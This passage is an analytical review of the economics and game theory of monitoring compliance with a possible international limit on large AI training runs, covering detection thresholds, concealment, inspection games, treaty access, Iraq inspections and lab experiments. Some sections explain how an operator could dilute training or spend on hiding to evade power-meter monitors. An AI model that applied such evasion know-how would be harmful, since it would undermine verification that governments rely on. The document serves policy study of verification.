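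A proactive detector accounts for a possible attacker and works out what distorted messages would look like. It changes the set of readings that trigger an alarm, and the attacker responds by blending the distributions of normal and abnormal messages so that they look more alike. Hu and colleagues plot the resulting detection rate against the false-alarm rate in what they call an equilibrium receiver operating characteristic curve. The proactive detector does worse than it would without an attacker, but better than the passive one.

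Their attacker is stronger than a real operator in one respect, because it can produce any distribution of messages if it accepts the penalty, whereas a data centre is limited by its hardware. The rule in Kimpson and colleagues' model uses those limits and assumes nothing about how often operators cheat or what they give up to evade detection. It raises an alarm only when the energy used exceeds the most that honest work could have needed. If the measured limits are right, it never flags a compliant operator, but it also misses every violation that fits within them. A monitor willing to accept some false alarms could set a lower threshold and catch more violations.

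Repeated checks need a further adjustment. A monitor that tested a compliant industry once a month, with a 5% false-alarm rate each time, would accuse it at least once in 46% of years if the tests were independent. Kimpson and colleagues, in their work on detecting the rhythm of training, use a rule that keeps the overall false-alarm rate fixed however long the monitor watches. For each five-minute window they calculate p, the probability that a site with no large training run would produce a score at least as high, and multiply a running total by 1/(2√p). A window with p = 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, one with p = 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one with p close to 1 halves it. The alarm sounds when the total passes 1,000, which limits the overall chance of a false alarm to 0.1% as long as a compliant site's windows are independent.

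Very diluted training can permanently escape detection under this rule. If readings follow a normal distribution, the total grows on average only when training shifts each reading by more than about 0.4 standard deviations. In the dilution example, that is about 80 chips a site. Below that level, the total tends to shrink however long the monitor watches. Kimpson and colleagues simulated the most effective disguise they found, and the evidence did not grow on average in 25 of 200 runs, although the disguise also made training much less efficient. The monitor could tune the rule to weaker signals, but it would then take longer to catch stronger ones.

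## Theory of how much monitoring to buy when hiding responds

A monitor must also decide how much checking to pay for. The usual starting point is a 1968 argument by the economist Gary Becker that an authority can save money by checking rarely and fining heavily. If offenders care only about their average loss, a 1% chance of a $10,000 fine deters as well as a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine and needs fewer inspectors, so the fine should be as large as possible.

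Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, questions this conclusion because offenders can spend money to avoid getting caught. According to *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections*, the detection probability in Malik's model rises with the regulator's monitoring and falls with the offender's efforts to hide. A larger fine gives offenders more reason to hide. The fine only moves money from the offender to the state, but money spent on hiding is lost to both, so the largest possible fine may not be the best one.

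### Monitoring against hiding

A simple model, separate from Malik's, illustrates the size of the effect. The monitor buys m units of monitoring and the violator puts in e units of hiding effort. The detection probability is m/(m + e), so equal amounts give 50%. Each unit of hiding costs the violator g, and detection brings a sanction worth S. The violator's expected loss is

S·m/(m + e) + g·e.

The violator hides until one more unit would cost as much as it saves in expected sanctions, which happens when m + e = √(Sm/g). This gives

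least expected loss = 2√(gmS) − gm, and detection probability = √(gm/S),

as long as m is below S/g. Above that level hiding doesn't pay, detection is certain and the loss is simply S. A violator complies if it would gain less from the violation than this expected loss.

With g = 1, m = 1 and S = 100, the violator buys 9 units of hiding and the monitor catches it 10% of the time. Its expected loss is 19, of which 10 comes from the sanction and 9 from hiding. If the sanction rises to 400, the violator buys 19 units, detection falls to 5% and the expected loss rises to 39. The heavier sanction deters more, but not as much as it would if hiding had stayed at 9 units, which would have raised the loss to 49.

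The next table keeps the sanction at 100 and varies the monitoring.

| Monitoring (m) | Hiding (e) | Detection probability | Violator's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10% | 19 |
| 4 | 16 | 20% | 36 |
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 75 |
| 64 | 16 | 80% | 96 |
| 100 | 0 | 100% | 100 |

Hiding rises with monitoring until m reaches S/4g, which is 25 here, and then falls. More monitoring at first gives the violator more reason to hide, but when monitoring is heavy, each unit of hiding achieves so little that the violator cuts back. The violator chooses 16 units of hiding whether monitoring is 4 or 64, so the amount of concealment that inspectors uncover is a poor guide to how well they are doing.

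The first unit of monitoring deters every violator that would gain less than 19, while the last 36 units add only 4 to a violator's expected loss. When the gain is small compared with the sanction, the monitoring needed to deter it is roughly the gain squared, divided by 4gS. A training run worth twice as much therefore takes about four times as much monitoring to deter. If the cost of hiding falls to a quarter, the monitor must buy exactly four times as much monitoring to deter the same gain. If hiding costs almost nothing, the monitor cannot afford enough monitoring to deter a violation.

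The model favours the monitor by assuming that a violator that makes no effort to hide always gets caught. At a commercial data centre, lawful work may provide some cover for free. Suppose it provides the equivalent of 9 units of hiding. With one unit of monitoring and a sanction of 100, the violator would have bought 9 units anyway, so the detection probability stays at 10%. But the violator no longer pays for those units, so its expected loss, and with it the deterrent, falls from 19 to 10. To bring the loss back to 19, the monitor would have to buy about 2.3 units of monitoring instead of one.

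### What heavier sanctions do to detection

*On avoidance activities in fishery enforcement models* points out that Malik's objection to the largest fine applies only when that fine deters some offenders but not others. Suppose that some violators would gain 30 and others 200, and that the monitor buys one unit. A sanction of 100 deters neither group. A sanction of 400 deters those who would gain 30, but the rest now spend 19 on hiding instead of 9. Raising the sanction to 900 deters nobody else and only pushes spending on hiding up to 29 and detection down to 3.3%. A sanction just above 240 would have deterred the same violators with less wasted on hiding. A sanction above about 10,100 would deter everyone, so nobody would hide.

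An arms control monitor wants to detect violations so that it can try to stop them, but it may not care how much a rival government wastes on concealment, and might even welcome the waste. With one unit of monitoring and a sanction of 100, 90 out of 100 violators escape detection. Raising the sanction to 400 cuts the detection rate from 10% to 5%, so it reduces the number of undetected violations only if it deters at least six of the 100 violators. With 25 units of monitoring, the same increase cuts the detection rate from 50% to 25%, so it has to deter at least 34. A monitor that already detects many violations therefore has more to lose from heavier sanctions than one that detects few.

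Violations can also become more serious. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) find, in a model of price-fixing companies, that a higher fine can lead companies to overcharge customers by more, because they put more effort into avoiding detection and so face less risk. In the model, this happens only when a leniency programme is in force.

*Detection Avoidance* (Sanchirico, 2006) argues that punishing hiding as well as the underlying violation works poorly, because it encourages offenders to hide less but to take more trouble concealing whatever hiding they still do. A treaty that added a penalty for tampering with meters would discourage some tampering and make the rest harder to find. Sanchirico thinks it is often more effective to make hiding difficult by designing investigations that exploit the limits of people's memory and reasoning and the fragility of conspiracies. A covert training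 run that lasted months would need many engineers to keep their false accounts consistent, so interviewing them separately might make hiding considerably harder.

In the model, raising the cost of hiding is as useful as buying more monitoring, because only the product gm matters. As Baker and colleagues note, a violator will tend to choose the route where it is least likely to get caught. The monitor should therefore spend most where hiding is cheapest, allowing for the other expenses of a secret cluster. Suppose a unit of hiding costs 1 at a declared site and 4 at a secret cluster, and the monitor can afford 10 units of monitoring. If the monitor splits them evenly, the violator would choose the declared site, where its expected loss is about 40. If the monitor puts 8 units on declared sites and 2 on the search for secret clusters, the expected loss is about 49 on both routes.

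Another option is to make the penalty less sensitive to the reading. *Optimal Contracts Under Costly State Falsification*, by the economists Jeffrey Lacker and John Weinberg, studies a similar problem in contracts between someone with a risky income, who can falsify it at a cost, and a partner who can bear the risk. For many kinds of falsification cost, the best contract that gives no reason to falsify ignores differences in income over a lower range. Above that range, payments rise with income by less than one for one. Similarly, if hiding a megawatt costs an operator 3, a penalty that rises by 2 for each megawatt on the meter gives it no reason to hide any, though this penalty deters less training than a steeper one would. The paper adds that the best contract overall may involve some falsification. A monitor might also have to tolerate some hiding. In the earlier power-meter example, hiding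 the first sliver of power costs almost nothing, so only a penalty that ignored the meter would remove all reason to hide.

### Checking without a commitment to check

So far the monitor has chosen how much to check and stuck to that amount. If it buys slightly more than one unit in the first example, it deters everyone who would gain 19. But once they are deterred, it no longer has a reason to pay for checking, as with the power-meter alarms at the start.

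Game theorists have studied this problem since the Cold War, when Melvin Dresher and Harold Kuhn modelled inspections under arms agreements, according to *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015). In the model, suppose every site would gain 19 from violating, a unit of monitoring costs the monitor 0.45, and catching a violation is worth 100 to it. If the monitor can't commit in advance, it will monitor only if violations are common enough to make checking worthwhile. With one unit of monitoring and 9 of hiding, a little more monitoring raises the detection probability at a rate of 9 percentage points per unit. At a site in violation, that increase is worth 9 per unit of monitoring, so it repays the cost of 0.45 only if at least 5% of sites are in violation.

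| Per 1,000 sites | Monitoring at each site | Violations | Violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanction 100 | 1 | 50 | 5 |
| Sanction 400 | 0.23 | 44 | 1 |
| Sanction 100, hiding four times cheaper | 4 | 200 | 20 |
| Sanction 100, with a commitment to check | just over 1 | 0 | 0 |

Quadrupling the sanction hardly reduces violations. It mostly lets the monitor cut its checks until violating is worthwhile again. The number of violations caught falls by about four-fifths, which an official could easily present as successful deterrence, though 44 sites are still in violation. Catching no violations could mean that no site is violating, as in the last row, or that the monitor has stopped checking. Langlais, in *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence*, finds a stronger version of this effect in an extension of Malik's model, where a more repressive policy can lead to fewer arrests while offenders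 commit more crimes.

Thorough inspections of a random sample would tell these cases apart. In a hundred such inspections, inspectors would find about four violations under the heavier sanction and none under the commitment. However, states may not allow inspections that intrusive.

*Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* (Wittman 1989) reports several "paradoxes of information" of this kind, including that states will use a verification technology less often the better it is. In the earlier alarm example, the monitor investigated about 37% of alarms from an instrument that caught 90% of violations. It would have to investigate 67% if the instrument caught only half. A drop in inspections after a better instrument arrives therefore does not necessarily mean that the monitor has lost interest.

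In the example, a monitor that could commit to its strategy would remove the remaining violations at almost no extra cost. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses an inspector that has a fixed number of visits to spread over a longer period and faces a party that can count them. If the inspector can commit to its equilibrium strategy, the party acts legally for as long as any visits remain. A monitor with an annual quota would therefore have reason to save one visit until December.

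In *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, O'Neill (1991) doubts that governments can make such commitments. A government that had fixed its standard of evidence in advance would sometimes have to accuse a partner it believed innocent and damage a treaty it wanted to keep. O'Neill therefore assumes no commitment unless there is an identifiable mechanism that would force the government to carry it out. Paying for inspectors years ahead seems easier to arrange than a binding promise to accuse, so a treaty may be able to commit a monitor to inspect even if it can't commit a government to act on the findings.

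The right amount of monitoring also depends on whom it is meant to influence. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger 1991) distinguishes partners who will violate regardless, partners who will comply regardless, and partners whom the threat of detection can deter. It derives conditions under which it is best not to verify at all. For example, if a government is almost sure that its partner would comply anyway, checking adds little deterrence and mainly produces false alarms.

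### The price of monitoring a pause

In the game of two countries that pause AI development, Gan has both countries pay for monitoring in advance. In the main example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0, and a secret advance that the rival never answers 3.2. A country caught advancing falls back to the open race. At the start of the pause, a finding helps if it arrives within 12 months, and deterrence then takes at least 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. Mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more to each country than an open race, and monitoring costs each country 27 per monthly finding, so neither will pay for more than 0.056 findings a month.

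The gap between these two figures narrows as computing grows. After two years of compliance, a secret programme could catch up with the frozen frontier in under six months instead of 12, so monitoring has to work about twice as fast. After about 19 months, the needed rate exceeds the rate the countries will pay for. Halving the cost of monitoring would postpone this to nearly 32 months, and doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start.

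In Gan's game, the rate of findings depends only on what the two countries pay. If a violator could also cut that rate by more than about 43%, at little cost to itself, the monitoring needed on the first day would cost more than the countries were willing to pay. An agreement with such narrow margins probably needs hard-to-evade monitoring even more than cheap monitoring.

### Why a better system can leave more doubt

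A better verification system can deter more cheating even if it leaves a government less sure what an alarm means. O'Neill argues that Eugene Rostow, then head of the US arms control agency, chose the wrong goal in 1981 when he promised verification rules that would make ambiguous situations less likely.

In O'Neill's model, one government, the observer, watches another for violations and then decides whether to accuse it. The watched government knows how much it would gain by cheating without being accused, but the observer knows only that the gain is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The watched government gets −1 if it cheats and is accused, and 0 if it complies. The observer gets 1 if the other government complies and isn't accused, −1 if it misses a violation, and 0 if it makes any accusation.

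| | Original system | Improved system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an alarm if the other side cheats | 30% | 76% |
| Chance of an alarm if it complies | 20% | 10% |
| How often the other side cheats | 53% | 12% |
| Chance of a violation after an alarm | 63% | 50% |
| Chance of a violation after an all-clear | 50% | 3% |

After an alarm from the improved system, the observer is as uncertain as possible, putting the chance of a violation at 50%. The improvement makes an alarm about five times as strong as evidence, because it now multiplies the odds of a violation by 7.6 instead of 1.5. But the odds before the alarm are nearly nine times lower, because few governments risk cheating against a system that good. The observer reasonably suspects a false alarm and accuses the other side after only 62% of alarms.

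Doubt after an alarm is also rarer, because alarms are rarer, and an all-clear becomes reassuring when before it was worthless. On the stated payoffs, the observer's average result rises from about 0 to 0.77. (O'Neill prints 0.73 and 0.89, apparently because the calculation adds the losses from missed violations instead of subtracting them. The improved system is better either way.)

As in the earlier model of punishment based on poor intelligence, a better monitoring system does not always reduce cheating. In O'Neill's second example, the improvement lowers the chance of an alarm from 20% to 10% when a party complies, but raises it only from 44% to 46% when a party violates. The observer used to make some accusations even after an all-clear, and now almost never does. False accusations fall from 24% to 10%, while cheating rises slightly, from 12.5% to 14.3%. O'Neill calls such a system "sluggish"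 because it suits an observer that is slow to accuse, and finds that both governments prefer it to the old one. For the same reason, an instrument that seldom raises false alarms at compliant data centres could be worth buying even if it caught hardly any more violators.

O'Neill also proves that when cheating becomes more expensive, it becomes less likely, and the observer should demand more evidence before accusing. O'Neill's example is a flash that an American satellite recorded near southern Africa in 1979. It looked like a nuclear test, but the ocean there was too rough to be a natural choice of site. The proof takes the added expense as given, so it would not cover a state that chose rough water because nobody would suspect a test there.

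### When detection methods go out of date

Violators may also try to make the monitor's instruments useless. *Dynamic monitoring of adaptive fraud* (Baha, 2022) models an offender who can pay for a new hiding technology that makes its violations undetectable until the monitor pays for a new detection method. Only the offender knows whether the monitor's current methods still work. Catching a violation proves to the monitor that they do, but with each month that it catches none, it doubts them more, until it decides to upgrade. After every upgrade or detection, the offender buys a new way to hide with some probability.

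Whether this contest starts depends on how much more the offender earns when its violations are undetectable. If a new technology costs 100 and the offender discounts the future at 10% a year, an extra gain below 10 a year does not justify buying it. In that case, neither side invests, and violations remain detectable. If the gain is larger, the two sides may take turns overtaking each other, or the monitor may give up and leave violations permanently undetectable.

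If the contest continues, the monitor must upgrade often enough that the offender only just recovers the price of its technology. Baha's formula gives an upgrade about every 6.9 years for an extra gain of 20 a year, and about every 2.9 years for a gain of 40. Heavier penalties speed up the contest because they widen the difference between detectable and undetectable violations. In Baha's example of cyberattacks, doubling the penalty cuts the intensity of detectable attacks to a quarter but makes undetectable attacks relatively more attractive. Beyond a certain level, heavier penalties increase the average amount of wrongdoing.

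Baha also compares policies with the same average penalty, such as a 10% chance of losing 100 and a 5% chance of losing 200. In Becker's argument, these deter equally, and the one with fewer checks is cheaper. In Baha's model, the monitor does better with more frequent detection and smaller penalties, because it learns sooner when its methods have stopped working, and the offender therefore invests less often in hiding. Baha's comparison leaves out the cost of running the extra checks, which was Becker's reason for preferring large fines.

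The offender in Baha's model never stops offending altogether, so detecting nothing is always a bad sign for the monitor. Under an arms control agreement, detecting nothing may mean that everyone is complying, and a monitor that upgraded its instruments after every year without a detection would waste a lot of money. It could instead arrange for a cooperating data centre to run a mock violation, hidden as well as its own experts could manage, and see whether the inspectors noticed.

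## Theory of how much monitoring a state will accept

Even a monitor that can afford thorough inspections needs the other state to admit its inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to limiting weapons. Both sides would save money by not arming, and a state could prove its compliance by giving inspectors full access. But full access also reveals the state's weaknesses, and the inspectors' government may then do better by attacking than by keeping the agreement.

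### A minimum and a maximum

In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states divide something of value in each of many short periods. The monitor moves first, either offering a division or taking a costly action such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. After an offer, the other state opens or closes itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. A costly action or a rejection ends the game in a war or an arms race.

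If the state accepts, it secretly decides whether to spend k on arming, which succeeds with probability λ. Success is obvious at once, and the newly armed state can demand a larger share from then on. The monitor raises no false alarms and detects a failed attempt with probability τ, which is higher when the state is open.

Without a deal, the state arms and stays closed. Coe and Vaynman point out in their appendix that it stays closed because openness would weaken it in a conflict, not to hide its arming, which everyone expects.

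Under a deal, the monitor makes better offers for as long as it detects no arming. If we ignore the small discount for one period's delay, an open deal has to satisfy two inequalities:

transparency: (λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

security: E + X ≤ T

In the first, λ + τ(1 − λ) is the chance that an attempt to arm is discovered. S is how much more the two states together get from a deal than from a conflict, and is also the most the monitored state can lose if the deal collapses. G is how much better off that state would be after arming successfully than after being punished. In the second, E is what the monitor could get from a conflict by using what it has learned, and X is what the other state could get by shutting the inspectors out and arming. T is the total value available. If E + X is larger than T, no division of T satisfies both states.

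The first inequality sets a minimum level of access and the second a maximum, because E grows with access. If the minimum is above the maximum, no level of access supports a deal. If access had no effect on E, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. This last result assumes that periods are short enough for the monitor to react before much arming occurs.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose T is 100. A war today would give the monitor 60 and the other state 30, and destroy 10, so S is 10. A newly armed state would get 72 from a war, so G is 42. Each attempt to arm uses up 0.2 and succeeds 10% of the time. The temptation is then 0.1 × 42 − 0.2 = 4, and the monitor has to detect at least a third of failed attempts. X is 0.1 × 72 + 0.9 × 30 − 0.2 = 34, so E must not exceed 66. What the monitor learns can therefore improve its war prospects by at most 6.

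Now measure access by coverage, the share of a site's equipment and records that the monitor can examine. Let each percentage point of coverage add one point to the detection probability and 0.1 to E. The deal then needs coverage of at least 33% and at most 60%. (The example holds S and G fixed, although in the full model both can change with access.)

Nobody knows the corresponding numbers for AI. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) use example values in a simpler game. Keeping an agreement is worth 1 to each state, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, losing it is worth 0, and any race has a 10% chance of ending in a catastrophe for both. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the first state to cheat has more than a 74% chance of winning the race. They think monitoring devices attached to chips could plausibly reveal cheating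 soon enough to prevent a lead that large. But if winning were worth 2, a 56% chance would be enough, and even a short head start could make cheating worthwhile.

### Inspectors in Iraq

Coe and Vaynman's most detailed case is Iraq between 1990 and 2003. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States could not confirm the suspension from a distance. Iraq had concealed the extent of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and it kept parts of that programme and most of its biological programme hidden until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995.

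To establish whether Iraq still had hidden weapons, inspectors would have had to inspect Saddam's palaces and the security office that had concealed the weapons programmes and also protected him. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. The United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had placed people in inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether giving the inspectors what they wanted would endanger the regime. Senior American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

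This is good evidence that a state with no banned weapons may refuse inspections, and that a monitor may misread the refusal. Coe and Vaynman also claim that without the danger to the regime, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war, but that is much harder to establish.

*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter based largely on captured Iraqi records, finds that Iraq limited its cooperation for most of the 1990s because it doubted that compliance would ever end the sanctions. "They didn't give us anything in exchange," Saddam told advisers in August 1991. The chapter finds more support for the regime-security explanation after 1998, when the United States had made clear that sanctions would last as long as Saddam did. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020) describes a related trap in which new admissions made sanctions relief unlikely, but continued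 denial also kept the sanctions in place. If a state expects no reward for complying, it has little to lose when a deal collapses, so better monitoring alone will not deter it from cheating.

Scholars also disagree about American motives. In *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, Stieb (2023) divides them into those who think the main aim was to remove a threat from weapons and terrorism and those who think it was to preserve and extend American dominance. If the second group is right, even perfect inspections might not have prevented the invasion.

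Coe and Vaynman weaken the conventional explanation that Saddam left doubt about his weapons to deter Iran. They cite research by Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence for it, and the chapter on Iraqi records found no new evidence either.

### How commercial cover closes the range

Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more intrusive when a weapon resembles something civilian. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow the years of work in open shipyards. They never agreed on limits for aircraft, since factories that built civilian planes could quickly switch to military ones. Inspectors might have been able to tell civilian production from military, but Britain feared that they would also discover how low its military stocks had fallen.

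Daley places AI computing between missile silos and biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and purely military, while in biotechnology one fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe call the two relevant properties distinguishability and integration.

In the example, commercial cover raises the coverage needed to reach the required detection probability, which stays at one third. If lawful work makes each point of coverage only two-thirds as informative, the minimum coverage rises from 33% to 50%. The required detection probability would itself rise if a violator could succeed faster because its commercial chips were already running. Doubling the chance of success in each period from 10% to 20% would raise the required probability from 33% to 78%.

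Monitoring a commercial site also exposes more information. Baker and colleagues list model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone who copies them can run), algorithms, training data and users' data. Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring itself causes no loss, but a company that loses trade secrets or customers is worse off even if the two states stay at peace. Their model can be extended to include this loss by subtracting it from both S and T. If each point of coverage causes a loss of 0.02, the maximum falls from 60% to 50% and the minimum rises from 50% to 59%, so no level of coverage meets both requirements.

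In the number line below, "[" marks the minimum coverage and "]" the maximum. All values are invented.

```
Coverage (%)          0         20        40        60        80        100
                      |---------|---------|---------|---------|---------|
No commercial cover                    [============]
Commercial cover                               [====]
Cover plus secrets                             ]   [
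```

The risk of model weights being stolen would further lower the maximum amount of monitoring a state will accept, because a rival could use them in an arms race. False alarms would also make a deal harder, and an unusually busy month at a data centre could be enough to cause one. Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their theory, but note that a state has less reason to comply if it may be punished anyway.

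Companies can also block monitoring that their government might accept. In the 1990s, the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The convention still has no standing inspection system, though Daley also blames disputes over export controls and defensive research.

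A government can reduce what inspections expose by choosing where to build. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centres apart from other data centres and from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors find fewer unrelated secrets. An agreement could also restrict the lawful activity that provides cover for violations. Coe and Vaynman mention that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, which would have made mechanised armies easy to detect but enormously disrupted civilian life. Switching off commercial chips would be a milder restriction of the same kind.

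### Measuring less

The most promising reply is to measure only what the agreement covers. In the early 1980s, during talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time, but later concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty used narrower methods. At one Soviet missile plant, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a neutron-based radiation detector that inspectors also had for distinguishing the banned SS-20 from the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Both sides signed the treaty understanding that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

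An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), argues that a check that revealed only whether a state was complying might involve no trade-off. A power meter is a crude step in this direction, since it may indicate the kind of work a site does but not its content. Its accuracy against a violator who disguises the work is a separate problem.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) describes a more ambitious design. Devices on a data centre's network cables record the traffic, but the monitor receives only hashes, short codes that commit the operator to the data without revealing it. The monitor later picks a random sample of hashes, and the operator feeds the matching data into an isolated computer inside the facility. That computer checks the data against the hashes and the rules, and releases only an answer in a format both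 sides have agreed on, such as yes or no. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes hashing everything that enters or leaves the site.

In the example with commercial secrets, suppose a narrow measurement halves what each point of coverage exposes but also reduces detection by a quarter. The minimum coverage rises to 74%, but the maximum rises to 100%, so a deal is possible again. A deal would still be possible if the measurement reduced detection by up to about 43%.

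Real systems may not offer such a good tradeoff, because even a narrow answer can require very broad data collection. Cankaya argues that totals, such as the split between training and serving customers, are not enough to catch covert development, and wants evidence that identifies every piece of work the chips do. The operator's secrets are then safe only if the isolated computer never leaks. Baker and colleagues expect that violators will be able to get around most technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. The Oxford report says it is uncertain how well confidential computing (hardware that keeps data hidden while processing it) would resist extremely sophisticated attacks.

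As Cankaya notes, a "no" result in yes-or-no monitoring could come from cheating, a hardware fault or a mistake in the checking software, so the two sides would need to agree on a series of increasingly revealing investigations. Compliant operators would sometimes have to go through them, so a state deciding whether to accept this kind of monitoring should consider the risk of having to reveal more than a yes or no, even if it complies.

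Coe and Vaynman suggest giving monitoring access to a third party that reports only whether a state complies. Both sides would have to trust it to report violations and keep everything else secret, and the American infiltration of the UN inspection teams in Iraq is a poor precedent. Aarne and Petrie propose a technical substitute in which each bloc builds its own version of the processor that verifies a chip's activity, and the device locks if the two processors' results differ.

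### Better analysis cuts both ways

Daley doubts that better technology will settle the matter, because the same AI tools that detect a prohibited run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking compliance data. A series of summary reports may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of breakdowns may reveal how reliable a country's computing is. A state also has to consider what a rival could learn from stored data with the tools available in ten years. If it restricts access, the monitor becomes less certain and asks for more access.

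In the example with commercial secrets, if better analysis makes each point of coverage 50% more informative about both violations and secrets, the minimum coverage the monitor needs falls from 59% to 39%, and the maximum the other state will accept falls from 50% to 33%. A deal is still impossible. To make one possible, detection would have to improve by about 15% more than disclosure. Uneven progress can also rule out a deal that was possible before. In the case with cover but no commercial losses, where coverage of 50% to 60% was acceptable, analysis that improved detection by 20% and disclosure by 50% would leave the minimum above the maximum.

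A technically stronger monitor can therefore make agreement harder, as Daley claims, but only when disclosure grows faster than detection. Narrow measurements are meant to make detection grow faster. Daley asks for systems that let the inspected state check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on, and for limits on how long the monitor may keep it. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of this kind in six small verification tasks, but Daley considers the approach unproven across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

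The prospects for monitoring that a state will accept probably depend on what the monitor has to verify. Participants at the *AViD Workshop 2026* thought that operators could already prove which version of a model they were running without handing over its weights. Proving that no chip at a busy commercial site did prohibited training is far harder, because the check has to account for nearly everything the site does, including the work of customers who never agreed to inspection.

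## Laboratory experiments on signal jamming

In the simplest signal-jamming models, people distort a reading whenever they benefit from doing so, and observers correct for the distortion exactly. Researchers can hardly test this with data from real firms, because they rarely know what information the observers had when making decisions. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter controls what each participant knows.

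Koch, Morgenstern and Raab (2009), in *Career concerns incentives*, tested a simple version of Holmström's model of managers' careers on 84 students in Bonn and London. Groups of three managers and four employers played 12 rounds. In every round the computer gave each manager an ability between 0 and 19, with all values equally likely, without telling the manager. The manager then chose an effort between 0 and 19. An effort of 5 cost 1.80, an effort of 12 cost 6.84 and an effort of 19 cost 18.43.

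Employers saw only the sum of ability and effort, and each offered every manager a wage. An employer who hired a manager earned that manager's ability minus the wage. Effort was therefore worthless to employers, and managers had no reason to exert it except to look more able. In a control treatment with other students, employers also saw each manager's ability, so effort could not mislead them.

The theory predicts no effort in the control. When ability is hidden, employers should subtract the effort they expect, so one more unit of effort should raise the wage by one. The twelfth unit costs 0.91 and the thirteenth 1.10, so managers should stop at 12. (Lower efforts can also be equilibria if employers draw odd conclusions from results they did not expect.)

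Students playing managers chose an average effort of 6.96 when their ability was hidden and 4.17 in the control, where it was visible. The difference of 2.8 is a better measure of jamming than the 6.96, because some students evidently wasted effort by mistake. The best choice in the control was zero, and nobody could choose less, so mistakes could only raise the average. Average effort in the control fell from about 6 in the early rounds to about 3 by the end. Students did distort the signal more when they stood to gain from it, as the theory predicts.

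Managers stopped well short of an effort of 12 because employers gave the reading less weight than the theory predicts. Each extra unit of effort raised the two highest wage offers by only about 0.47. At that weight, equating the cost of the last unit of effort with what it brings in gives a best effort of 5, and Koch and colleagues get the same figure from the employers' actual bids. A manager who chose 7 paid 1.12 more and got about 0.94 back in higher wages, a loss of only about 0.18. Holmström's formula therefore predicts managers' effort fairly well when it uses the weight employers actually applied.

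### How well employers corrected

After the eighth round, Koch and colleagues asked employers what average ability they would expect behind each possible result. The average answers did not differ significantly from the true abilities. Fewer than 3% of employers' and managers' stated beliefs were logically impossible, such as an ability of 5 behind a result of 2.

But employers reached these estimates by discounting high results more than low ones, whereas in theory they should have subtracted the same amount from every result. The larger discount for high results made sense because managers' effort levels varied widely. A result of 23 must include at least 4 units of effort, while a result of 6 may include none.

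The variance of managers' ability was about 33 and the variance of their effort about 24, so the best weight for employers to put on the reading was about 33/(33 + 24), or 0.58. By this rough calculation, the differences in effort would leave employers with about 42% of their initial uncertainty about ability. If all managers had chosen the same effort, none would have remained.

In the models of Fischer and Verrecchia and of Frankel and Kartik, this kind of noise comes from differences in motives or in skill at distortion. But the managers in the experiment all had the same costs and payoffs, and employers knew both. A monitor may therefore face strategic noise even from operators in identical positions, because they don't all reason alike.

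Employers often lost money even though their beliefs were accurate on average. Managers took the highest offer about 97% of the time, and that offer tended to come from the employer who had overestimated them most, a problem economists call the winner's curse. The share of accepted offers that lost money for the employer fell from 77% in the first six rounds to 36% in the last six.

Managers with hidden ability earned slightly more than those in the control (10.77 a round against 9.89), but the difference was not statistically significant. In theory they should have earned less, because they pay for effort that does not deceive anyone.

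Something similar could happen if several governments read the same meter and any one of them could act alone. If each of four governments would wrongly accuse a compliant site 10% of the time, and their errors were independent, at least one would accuse it 34% of the time. A joint inspectorate that pooled the four assessments would avoid most of these accusations.

Employers also learned faster than managers, probably because their mistakes cost them more money. In the control, employers who bid more than a manager's visible ability lost an average of 16.39 per round, and such bids soon became rare. Managers who wasted effort in the control lost money in only 11 of 129 rounds, and many kept wasting effort.

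### Effort that shows goodwill

An earlier experiment, Irlenbusch and Sliwka's *Career Concerns in a Simple Experimental Labour Market* (2003), had apparently refuted the theory. It used the same abilities and effort costs, with 112 students in Erfurt, but each round had two periods, and a manager's ability was the same in both. Employers made offers before each period, and managers' effort added to the employers' profits. The table shows effort in the first period, when managers could still influence a later wage.

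| | Koch and colleagues | Irlenbusch and Sliwka |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted effort, ability hidden | 0 to 12 | 12 |
| Observed effort, ability hidden | 6.96 | 3.54 |
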